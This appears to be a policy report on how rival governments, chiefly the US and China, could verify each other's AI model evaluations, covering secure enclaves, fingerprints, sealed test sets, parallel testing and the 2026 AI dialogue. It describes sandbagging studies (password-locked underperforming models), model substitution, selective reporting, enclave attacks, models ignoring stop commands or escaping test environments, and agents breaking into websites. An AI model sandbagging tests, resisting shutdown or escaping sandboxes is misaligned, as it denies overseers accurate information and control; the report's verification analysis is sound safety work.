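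Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Chinese officials do take the general problem seriously. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems.

### Chinese claims about American models

Chinese officials have made claims about American models without citing tests that others could repeat. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. The Standard's report on his claim mentions no Chinese evaluation to support it. TC260's Framework 3.0 relies on industry reports for its examples of misbehaving models.

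Chinese institutes may have tested American models without publishing the results. But they would face an obstacle that CAISI does not, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the parameters of their leading models. A Chinese tester would have to use the companies' online services, with the safeguards on, and the companies could change the model or cut off access before anyone repeated the test.

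### Which differences the testers could explain

| Difference | Size | Did the testers find the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's first and corrected GSM8K scores | 6.3 points | Yes: answer extraction and length limits |
| British and American GSM8K scores after the repair | 1.6 points | No |
| British and American SQuAD 2.0 scores | 9.4 points | Partly: two parts of the prompt changed together |
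| GLM-5.2 in mathematics, with and without Z.ai's prompt | 5 to 10 per cent | Yes: CAISI ran both versions |
| People and the LLM judge on 400 Japanese prompts, first model | 10 points | Mostly: the judge accepted harmful answers that opened with a warning |
| Japanese and Mandarin tests in different technical environments | No figure in the main findings | No |
| Effect of temperature on Models E and F | Significant for E only | No: the testers suspected other settings but did not test them |
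| A larger model's worse result on fraud in Korea's test | Visible in one of two pairs | No |

The testers could explain a difference when they were able to change one thing and rerun the test, or when they could read each other's logs. CAISI needed no help from Z.ai because it had the model and could vary the prompt itself. For GSM8K, three friendly governments met every week and exchanged code and transcripts. With only the final scores, a hostile reader could have seen that Singapore's result differed from the others and blamed its competence or honesty, when the cause was a few lines of code.

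The unexplained differences are mostly small, and the institutes had little reason to pursue them because the exercises were meant to improve methods. A gap of 1.6 points in school mathematics hardly matters, but a gap of the same size could decide a dispute between rival governments over whether a model had crossed a limit on hacking skills. None of these exercises tested whether rival governments could settle such a dispute.

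## How could one government check another's test result?

Suppose the United States tells China that a new American model solved only 12 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and is therefore safe to release. Before it relied on that score, the Chinese government would have to establish four things:

- The tested model is the one people use. A provider might serve a smaller, compressed or retrained model under the same name, on purpose or by accident, a problem that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) sets out.
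- The tester ran the protocol it describes.
- Nobody trained or instructed the model to do badly on the test. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging.
- The tester did not choose the most convenient result from many.

Choosing which result to publish can distort a score a lot. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a leading AI company tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the best. If 27 equally good versions took a test with a standard error of 3.2 points, the best score would be about 6 points too high on average, purely by chance. A government that wanted a model to look harmless could instead publish the lowest score, which would be about 6 points too low on average.

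The table shows how far each method of checking could settle these points.

| Method | Right model? | Stated protocol? | Full effort? | No selection? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the test on open weights | For the downloaded file | Yes | Partly | Yes | In use |
| Fingerprints of model and test | Only that two files match | Only that two files match | No | Partly | Routine in software, prototype for AI tests |
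| Secure hardware | Yes, if the chip is secure | Yes, if the chip is secure | No | Partly | Pilots |
| Neutral test site | Not by itself | Yes | Partly | Yes | Proposal |
| Inspectors | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Proposal |

### Rerunning the test

With an open-weight model, the second government can rerun the published protocol on its own copy, so it doesn't matter how many results the first tester threw away. CAISI and DeepSeek's matching scores on GPQA Diamond showed that this already works between the United States and China for simple tests.

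A rerun doesn't show which model answers when somebody uses the company's chatbot. To check that, or to check a closed model, an outsider can repeat the test through the public service and compare the scores, but this is a weak check. Suppose the tested model gets 91 per cent on a 198-question benchmark and a cheaper substitute gets 88. The standard error of the difference between two runs could be as large as 3.1 points, so the substitution would often go unnoticed.

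Researchers have also built tests that try to identify a model from its answers to chosen prompts. According to *CertClaim* (2026), several existing methods compare the service being tested with a single reference setup. An honest provider that changes how it runs the model can therefore appear to be cheating, while a retrained version of the model can be mistaken for the original. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) reports that methods that rely only on a model's outputs are not very robust against realistic substitution. Rival governments would find both false accusations and missed substitutions unacceptable.

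### Fingerprints

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same string. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct another file that matches the original string. A government could publish the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions next to the score. If it later showed these files to another government, that government could confirm that they were the ones named in the report.

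A fingerprint proves only that two files are identical, so a tester could publish the fingerprint of one model and run the test on another. Legitimate changes to a model also change its fingerprint. For example, CAISI's compressed copy of GLM-5.2 has a different fingerprint from the full-precision version, although most people would call them the same model.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose compressing the model inside secure hardware, which then signs a statement that the compressed model came from the original. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that developers keep signed records of every saved version of a model, along with its training data sources and evaluation results. Such records would help because developers often modify a model between the outside test and the release, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International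 Agreements About AI Development*. They suggest that a secure version history could limit how much a model may change in that time.

### Secure hardware

To show that a particular model really went through a particular test, the fingerprints have to come from a machine that neither side can manipulate. A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the computer's owner. It encrypts everything in memory and can prove to outsiders which software it is running. Trask and colleagues describe how two parties who distrust each other could use one:

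1. One party starts the enclave. Its only special power is that it can switch the enclave off.
2. The chip fingerprints each layer of software as it loads and signs the list with a secret key. The manufacturer publishes certificates that show the key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects. If the software is public and always builds into the same file, anyone can calculate the expected values.
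4. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the evaluator uploads the encrypted questions. Both approve the code that will run, though each may hide parts of its own code if those parts can only call functions from an agreed list.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed result.

A test can be run so that the evaluator never sees the model's parameters and the developer never sees the questions. In November 2026 Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, reported what they call the first such test of a company's frontier-class model on another organisation's closed benchmark. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from an unused reserve held by MLCommons, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute supplied a second private set. A 2024 pilot with the British institute and Anthropic had used the much older GPT-2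 and five rows of test data.

The 2026 pilot fell short of its own design in ways that would matter to a rival state. Google did not manage to run Gemini using only open-source components, so the evaluator, the non-profit AVERI, could not inspect all the code but agreed to go ahead anyway. Outsiders also can't rebuild the exact operating system, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the proof of what had run, so AVERI had to trust Google, which also owned the model and the cloud. China's government would hardly accept that arrangement for an American model, nor would Washington accept the equivalent from Alibaba.

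Speed is no longer the main obstacle, and Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small version of Llama 3.1 in an enclave without a graphics processor, and it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for a larger-format copy on an ordinary graphics processor. A year later, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of about 1 to 3 per cent on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, if the software was set up well. In 2024, the protection had worked on only one chip at a time. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in a low figure, and they did not test whether the protection holds. Microsoft runs a commercial service that proves which model, software and system prompt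 it uses, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

Security against a government is much less certain. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that researchers had extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves by reading the memory traffic inside a modern server, in some cases on fully updated machines. They could also use the keys to defeat Nvidia's protection. Someone with such a key could sign a false statement about which model had run. The Google pilot relied on Intel and Nvidia technology of this kind. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's first generation of these processors.

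Some designs, including *PAL\*M* (2026), exclude physical attacks from the threats they consider. That may be reasonable for a company renting a cloud server, but in a test between governments, the side with the most to hide might own the building where the server is kept. China would also have to trust American chip designers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which manufacturer's signature to trust. This makes a forged result less likely but a leak more likely, because breaking one enclave is enough to reveal both the model and the questions.

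Other hardware is still at the design stage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes tamper-resistant devices that would prove a test ran on the right model without revealing either side's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record a computing cluster's network traffic for later checks, so that the parties would not need a processor they both trust.

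Even with a perfect enclave, a developer could run 27 private tests and show the signed result of only one. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave publishes each result to a public log. This would prevent selective reporting only if the parties also registered every planned run beforehand and explained every run that somebody switched off.

### Neutral sites and inspectors

Two governments could instead run the test in a small data centre that both helped secure. The developer would bring the model, the evaluator would bring the questions, and staff from both sides could watch the machines. The evaluator could also go beyond a fixed list of questions there, for example by retraining the model or examining its internal data.

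The weak point of testing at a neutral site, as Scher and Thiergart observe, is that a government could bring the wrong model. Comparing fingerprints would help only if the evaluator could trust the fingerprint of the model in everyday use. The evaluator could also take a sample of requests and answers recorded from the public service, rerun the requests at the neutral site and check whether the answers match. Rounding differences between machines complicate this, since rerunning the same model may not give identical text.

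*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists building such trusted clusters among the unsolved practical problems. It also distinguishes checking what a state declares, including its evaluation results, from making sure the state has no undeclared data centres. The second task matters because none of the methods for checking a test result can rule out that a more dangerous model is running elsewhere.

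Using inspectors would require the least new technology. In Scher and Thiergart's proposal, international inspectors would watch the developer's staff carry out the evaluation, possibly with access to the code. They could see that the team ran all the tasks and counted all the failures. But they might not be able to tell whether the code they were shown was the code that was running, and greater access could expose more of the developer's secrets. Governments would also have to agree to let the inspectors in, which is a political question.

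Baker and colleagues also suggest whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, all of which could begin without technical breakthroughs. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a deception and how loyal they are. A faked test score might involve only a handful of engineers, which would make it harder to uncover this way than a secret data centre.

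### Did the model do its best?

All these methods can confirm that a model scored 12 per cent, but not that it couldn't have scored 60. The simplest way to lower a model's score is to tell it to score lower. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers told models to hit a particular accuracy on a general-knowledge test. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to this. Because a developer could hide such an instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), the fingerprints have to cover the system prompt as well as the parameters.

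A model that has been trained to underperform is harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. It trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and gave some models odd but harmless habits to confuse the testers. A second team had 160 hours of work to find the two, and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal data. It found one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three remaining models, so it judged one of the five correctly, compared with three if it had flagged none.

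The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models. It found the model it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the underperforming models to full performance. This training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so an increase did not prove that anyone had cheated.

This is more encouraging for governments than the teams' score suggests, because a government can estimate how dangerous a model is from the higher score alone. It needs to know why the score rose only if it wants to accuse the developer of sandbagging. Two governments could agree to retrain every model briefly before testing it and then report the result, which would also avoid an argument about motives. They would need the models' parameters, or a developer willing to retrain them inside an enclave.

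The evidence is limited to one team of testers and ten models, including those in a practice round. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for their own reasons. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) adds that a bad actor can also use a method for finding hidden ability to hide it better. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that testers have brought out everything a sufficiently advanced model can do.

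Secret test questions offer some protection, because a developer who hasn't seen the tasks can't train a model to fail those specific ones. The developer could still train the model to fail at hacking in general.

### What to publish and what to keep back

If a government keeps its test questions secret, nobody else can repeat the test. But publishing a test of weapons knowledge gives the public questions and answers about weapons. It may also make later test results less reliable, because models could be trained on the published questions.

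ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's institute in the Network's series, argues that evaluators should share information by default and use "selective disclosure" where openness would do harm. They should always disclose any conflict of interest, along with the details the Network already asks for, such as purpose, settings and uncertainty. They may withhold dangerous content, attack methods that would help criminals, and questions that could leak into training data. If they withhold a dangerous dataset, they should describe how they built and validated it, and perhaps publish a few synthetic examples.

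How much they disclose also depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as other governments or members of the Network, can get sensitive details under controls. The developer can get a full account of the weaknesses so it can fix them.

The Canadian scheme works well among allies, but it has no category for a rival. The United States would not trust China with questions about biological weapons, so China would get only the public version, which is enough to understand an American score but not to check it.

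ISED Canada also recommends that evaluators publish only part of a benchmark and keep the rest hidden as a control. If a model gets 85 per cent on the published questions and 70 per cent on equally hard hidden ones, it was probably trained on the published ones. The institute thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large share, because developers can use released questions to generate many similar ones for training. The size of that share is still in dispute.

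### Sealed test sets

A sealed test set is a compromise between publishing questions and hiding them. The evaluator commits to the questions before the test and reveals them later:

1. It writes the questions, answers and scoring rules, and adds a long random string so that nobody can confirm a guess at the contents.
2. It publishes the fingerprint of the whole file, together with the fingerprint of the model and the number of planned runs.
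3. It runs the test and publishes the score.
4. On an agreed date, it reveals the file. The other government recalculates the fingerprint and reruns the test on the same model.

If the fingerprints match, the evaluator did not change the questions or the scoring after it saw the results. The other government can also judge whether the questions were fair, though only after the test. An evaluator could still cheat by sealing ten tests and revealing only the one with the most convenient score, so both sides would have to agree to open every sealed file.

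The cryptography is old and simple, but this use of it between governments is only an idea. In the nearest published design, Schnabl and colleagues fingerprint the test set and log the result but keep the questions confidential. Sealing doesn't hide the questions from a closed model's developer if the evaluator sends them through the developer's ordinary service. To hide them, the evaluator would need an enclave.

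Opening the file can make the test unusable for later models, which may train on it. That loss is acceptable for mathematics problems but serious for hacking tasks that take experts weeks to build. A full set of weapons questions could never be revealed. The evaluator could instead fingerprint each question separately, with its own random string, and let the other government pick a few to see. Suppose the evaluator seals 500 questions along with the model's answers and marks, and the other government picks 50 at random. If 50 marks were false, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. If only ten were false, the chance would be about 65 per cent. The other government would still learn 50 dangerous questions, so for the most sensitive subjects even a sample may be too much.

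### Open-weight and closed models

How much of this machinery two governments need depends largely on whether they can download the model.

| | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can repeat the test | Anyone with enough computing power | Only those to whom the developer gives access |
| How to confirm the model's identity | Compare the file's fingerprint | Secure hardware, inspectors or trust |
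| How to look for hidden ability | Retrain the model | Ask the developer for permission |
| Who can change the model after the test | Anyone, in their own copy | The developer, for all users at once |

One government can easily check another's test of an open-weight model, but the result may not describe the copies people use later. Two governments could agree that a model refuses 95 per cent of requests for malware, and someone could then download it and train the refusals away. Casper and Mindermann therefore recommend that, before releasing an open model, developers test what it could do after being deliberately retrained for harm. Another government could repeat that test if it knew the retraining method.

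A closed model is harder to alter without the developer's knowledge, but the developer can replace it the day after the test without telling anyone. For the result to stay valid, the evaluator would need ongoing proof that the public service runs the tested version. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a treaty could require deployed models to run in enclaves that automatically check which version is running. They expect that the developer would have to take part in such a system but would not have to be trusted.

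Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability, so they are rarely the first to reach a dangerous capability. Governments can still use them to practice early. If two governments have already repeated a test on an open model, they will have less to argue about when they apply it to a closed one.

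## Could a shared protocol help China and the United States discuss risk?

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI risk, and the US government expects it to cover how developers test models before release. A shared evaluation protocol would suit these talks because each side could run it at home and compare results. If the results differed, the experts would have a specific discrepancy to discuss. A protocol would help much less with disputes about export controls or hostile intentions, which both governments raised at their first official meeting on AI.

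### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House, the American delegation raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. No second round followed. The talks probably stalled because each delegation brought a complaint that the other had no authority to settle.

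In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons (*O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz). This was a promise about policy, so they didn't need a common way to measure anything.

The subject came up again at the Beijing summit of May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He apparently meant a diplomatic arrangement, not a procedure for testing models. The immediate worry was Anthropic's Mythos, which had exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software and led banks to rush to repair their systems. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* also quotes Bessent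 saying Washington would put in "US best practices, US values" and then "roll those out to the world". Those remarks could reasonably make Chinese officials doubt that China would have much say in the protocol.

The September agreement was more concrete. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng would lead an AI dialogue, according to *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's account of the trade talks held in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. They held a first exchange on risks and benefits during those talks, and agreed to hold the next by the end of November and to open a communication channel for AI incidents.

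The dialogue is therefore part of the two countries' trade negotiations, and economic officials lead it. The same round of talks produced a working group on agriculture, with two lead ministries, a role for the regulators and a first meeting before the end of the year. The ministry describes nothing similar for AI, so it is unclear how the people who test models would take part.

Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and Trump agreed that they should keep talking about AI. Two days later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the dialogue and the incident channel. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence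 Dialogue".

Trump also told reporters that the United States was leading by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That position would rule out sharing advanced models, but probably not comparing test methods on a model that anyone can already download.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

*U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that Washington was preparing to make this proposal in early October. Bessent gave a fuller agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, saying he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to the Straits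 Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which quotes his prepared remarks.

Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) uses a slightly different term in Chinese, reporting that Bessent hoped to exchange *guīfàn* (规范) for testing large models. The word can mean norms, specifications or standards, so a Chinese reader might expect something firmer than an American who read "best practices". China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for cooperation in trade, technology and culture. The report does not mention any reply from him on testing.

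An editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), supported the dialogue two days later. It also accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep AI under human control (English wording from Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on sensible rules, according to United Daily News' *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通* (2026).

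The next day Bessent was more specific. He said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the summit includes this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no military limits, Centrum.cz reports.

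None of these accounts describes an exchange of testing practices in Shenzhen. The two sides may have left that to the second round of their AI dialogue, which they had confirmed for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Their teams had been discussing the agenda and the list of participants in person and online. No public account of that round seems to have appeared by early December, so it is uncertain whether it took place or, if it did, whether anyone discussed a test. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

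### Unofficial talks

Experts outside government have gone further into the details. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese specialists to discuss AI and security. Their work covers military AI testing and a shared glossary of AI terms. The participants can't commit their governments, but they can try out ideas that officials would find awkward to propose first.

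Testing is a promising subject for military talks because a country can explain how it tests a weapon without revealing how the weapon works. Suppose the Chinese and American armies both use software that identifies vehicles in drone images. They could compare how many images they test it on, whether some of the images include snow and smoke, and what error rate would stop them from using it. Neither would have to reveal its software or its scores.

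A test could also make the promise Bessent announced more concrete. Washington has not explained whether the promise requires someone to confirm each strike or only a commander to approve the operation as a whole. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An army could measure this by giving officers 200 simulated recommendations, 20 of them wrong. If the officers approved 18 of the 20 wrong ones, a person would have been involved in every decision but would have prevented only two of the mistakes.

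Liao also thinks experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Without such scenarios, testers don't know which errors matter most. Unofficial talks would be a good place to write them because participants wouldn't have to present them as their governments' views.

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, concludes that cooperation between the two countries looks more likely than it did a few months earlier. It draws on conversations with participants in unofficial talks, a former OpenAI engineer and a person involved in the Chinese negotiations. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could move first if Washington was slow. A California university or state agency could take part in a comparison of test methods, though the state could hardly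 agree an incident channel with Beijing.

### Do the two sides need common terms?

The case for a shared protocol usually starts with language, since two governments that mean different things by "risk" will struggle to compare it. But the dialogue between China and the United States went ahead even though they used different names for the technology. Trump wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the White House reported that Xi agreed. Beijing replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and continued to use "artificial intelligence" in its own statements.

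Other terms matter more because duties would depend on them. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on the value of at least minimal limits on AI. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). Yuyuan Tantian argues that the dialogue should begin by settling what counts as a "major risk" and which behaviour counts as serious loss of control, because further coordination is impossible without this.

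A glossary can prevent only some misunderstandings. Both sides might agree that "loss of control" means a model acting against its user's instructions, but one side's laboratory might count a model that finishes its current step after a stop command, while the other's counts only a model that disables the shutdown script. A protocol removes most of this ambiguity because it defines the behaviour by a procedure. For example, it could specify a task and test environment, require a stop command after ten steps, and count a failure if the model takes more than one further step.

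A shared test could count how often a model ignores a command to stop. Both governments could translate the procedure with little room for misunderstanding. It would also separate how often something happens from how bad it is, which the term "major risk" combines. The governments could agree that a model ignored the command in 6 runs out of 100 and still disagree about whether that is serious. But a model that always stops on command could evade control in other ways, so the two sides would need several such tests before they could say much about loss of control in general.

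### A parallel test on 300 questions

Parallel testing could give each side a result it can reproduce. Two parties run the same protocol separately and compare results, without sharing models or facilities. There is no public record of such a test between the American and Chinese governments, but one would be easy to design.

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory download the same open-weight model and ask it the same 300 harmless science questions in the same language. The model always answers 130 of them correctly and another 70 incorrectly. It has a 50 per cent chance of answering each of the remaining 100 correctly. The expected score is 180 out of 300, or 60 per cent.

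Only the 100 coin-flip questions can make two correct runs differ. The standard deviation of a single score is

$$\frac{\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}}{300} = \frac{5}{300} = 1.67 \text{ points}$$

Each laboratory has its own luck, so the standard deviation of the difference between them is larger by a factor of √2. In 95 per cent of cases, two single runs should agree within

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.67 = 4.6 \text{ points}$$

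If each laboratory runs the test five times and reports the average, the margin shrinks by a factor of √5, to 2.1 points.

If the American laboratory reports 60 per cent and the Chinese one 52, the two have almost certainly done something differently. Even with single runs, chance would produce a gap of 8 points or more only about once in 1,000 comparisons.

The laboratories would miss this if they used the usual standard error, which includes the variation from drawing a new set of questions. With scores of about 60 per cent on 300 questions, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between two scores would be 7.8 points. An 8-point gap would then look borderline, and each side could interpret it as it preferred. To get the right margin, the laboratories need to run each question several times.

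Repeated runs also make smaller faults easier to detect. If a difference in protocol shifts the score by 3 points on average, the gap between two single runs would exceed its margin only about 25 per cent of the time. The gap between two five-run averages would exceed its margin about 81 per cent of the time. Both comparisons would usually miss a fault that shifts the score by 1 point.

The laboratories can look for the cause without running the model again by exchanging transcripts and scoring each other's with their own software. The table shows what they would find in the two simplest cases, ignoring random variation.

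| What is scored | If the scoring differs | If the model's answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| American transcripts, American software | 60% | 60% |
| American transcripts, Chinese software | 52% | 60% |
| Chinese transcripts, American software | 60% | 52% |
| Chinese transcripts, Chinese software | 52% | 52% |

If the scoring differs, the experts can read the 24 or so questions that the two programs scored differently. If the model's answers differ, they can compare results question by question. If the model is as consistent as in this example, chance cannot explain why it answers a question correctly five times out of five in one laboratory and wrongly every time in the other. The affected questions may all involve long calculations, for example, which would suggest that one laboratory cut the model off too early. That laboratory can then raise the limit and run the test again.

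A real model might get one question right 90 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent. The laboratories can estimate these rates from their repeated runs and calculate the margin in the same way. They should agree on the margin beforehand. Even with identical protocols, about one comparison in 20 will fall outside a 95 per cent margin, so a programme of 20 benchmarks would probably produce one or two false alarms.

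Each laboratory should also commit to its result before it sees the other's, for example by publishing a cryptographic hash of its results file. Otherwise the second laboratory to report could adjust its score to match or embarrass the first.

Matching results would show that two laboratories that distrust each other can measure the same thing, but not that the test is good. Success with science questions would not prove that they could do the same with hacking agents, whose results depend on far more settings. The exercise would still be more informative than another statement of principle, because either side could find out that it was wrong.

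### Can a protocol turn a dispute about motives into one about methods?

If officials saw the 8-point gap without the transcripts, an American might suspect the Chinese laboratory of making an American model look weak, and a Chinese official might suspect the reverse. The transcripts allow experts to argue about a length limit instead. Three allied institutes had this kind of discussion in the Network's pilot, when Singapore's mathematics score came out too low, but they had no reason to suspect each other.

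Many of the accusations between Washington and Beijing are harder to convert. On 20 November Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that are being used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports. This claim raises at least three questions:

- Can a certain Chinese model help someone break into a network? Both countries could test this, if the model is open-weight and they agree on the tasks.
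- Did somebody use that model in a certain attack? Only evidence from the attacked computers, or from the attacker, could show this.
- Did the Chinese government want the attack to happen? No test of a model can answer that.

A protocol would help with the first question but not the other two. If both laboratories found that an American open-weight model was as helpful to hackers as the Chinese one, Washington would find it harder to present the danger as a Chinese one. If they found the Chinese model much more helpful, Beijing could not as easily dismiss the complaint as politics.

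A government can also dispute a method in bad faith. It could demand one more rerun after every unwelcome result, or object to the choice of questions once it has seen the score. The two sides could limit this by agreeing on the questions, the number of runs and a final date before they start. That agreement can't settle whether a subject such as political bias towards the Communist Party deserves a test.

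With a perfect protocol, the delegations at the Geneva meeting could have tested whether some models were easy to misuse. They would still have disagreed about American export controls, because China objected to the policy itself.

### When should one government alert the other?

The incident channel needs definitions more than any other part of the September agreement. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash, and who would handle communications on each side. Yuyuan Tantian wants the two sides to agree on which events they must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one of them fails to report.

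Test results could supply some of the triggers. For example, the two governments could agree to notify each other if a model breaks out of a standard test environment in at least 1 per cent of runs. A laboratory that tests a model exactly at that limit has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no escapes in 100 runs and a 5 per cent chance in 300. A rule that requires a notice after any escape in 300 runs would therefore catch most such models, but it would also flag a model with a true rate of 0.1 per cent about a quarter of the time. Too many of these false alarms could lead the other government to ignore the notices.

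A trigger based on tests also gives developers a reason to test less. A company that skips the 300 runs never has to report an escape. The rule would therefore have to require the test as well as the notice, which is a much bigger step for a government that relies on voluntary testing.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If an agent did this to a Chinese power company, Beijing would want to know after the first incident, when there would be no rate to report. For such cases the two sides need a trigger based on the event itself, such as an AI agent entering a computer system in the other country without permission, which they can identify without a benchmark.

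A shared protocol could still help after the notice. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such a break-in is not a deliberate attack. If both sides already recorded tests in the same form, the notice could include the model version, the task, the tools, the instructions and the log of what the agent did. Experts in the other country could check whether the log is consistent with an accident. If the model was open-weight, they could also repeat the task and see whether the agent broke out again.

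This would make an innocent explanation more plausible but would not prove it. A government that knew its agents tended to break out could deliberately point one at a foreign network and then report an accident. Repeating the task also takes days, while officials who fear an attack may have only hours. The protocol would be more useful for preventing the second misunderstanding than the first.

### How much to expect

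Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander favour a modest technical exchange between the two countries. This proposal fits the record best, because Bessent has publicly offered to exchange testing practices, a comparison on an open-weight model would disclose little, and failure would do neither leader much harm. The exchange would also show early on whether the two countries' testers can work together.

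CSIS, a Washington think tank, has published a more ambitious argument for basing governance on benchmarks. A number that both governments can reproduce would be a better basis for a rule than a phrase such as "human control". But using a benchmark to set a rule would be much riskier than using it to compare results. Once a model's release depends on its score, developers have a reason to train for the test, and a faulty question could block a safe model or allow the release of a dangerous one. The two governments would need some experience with parallel tests before they could judge whether any benchmark was good enough for a rule.

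In the Chinese business magazine Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would go beyond an exchange of practices. A common protocol could show whether a developer had met them, but each government would first have to impose them. Yuyuan Tantian would instead widen the dialogue to give more countries a voice. If this brought in more laboratories, a parallel test would be more informative, because a laboratory whose result differed from those of four others would know to check its own work first. However, agreeing on the test questions would take longer.

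Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the talks may give the two governments little more than a better understanding of each other's views. Nothing published about the November meetings contradicts him. But a parallel test is meant to provide roughly that understanding, and it would at least show where the two sides had misunderstood each other.

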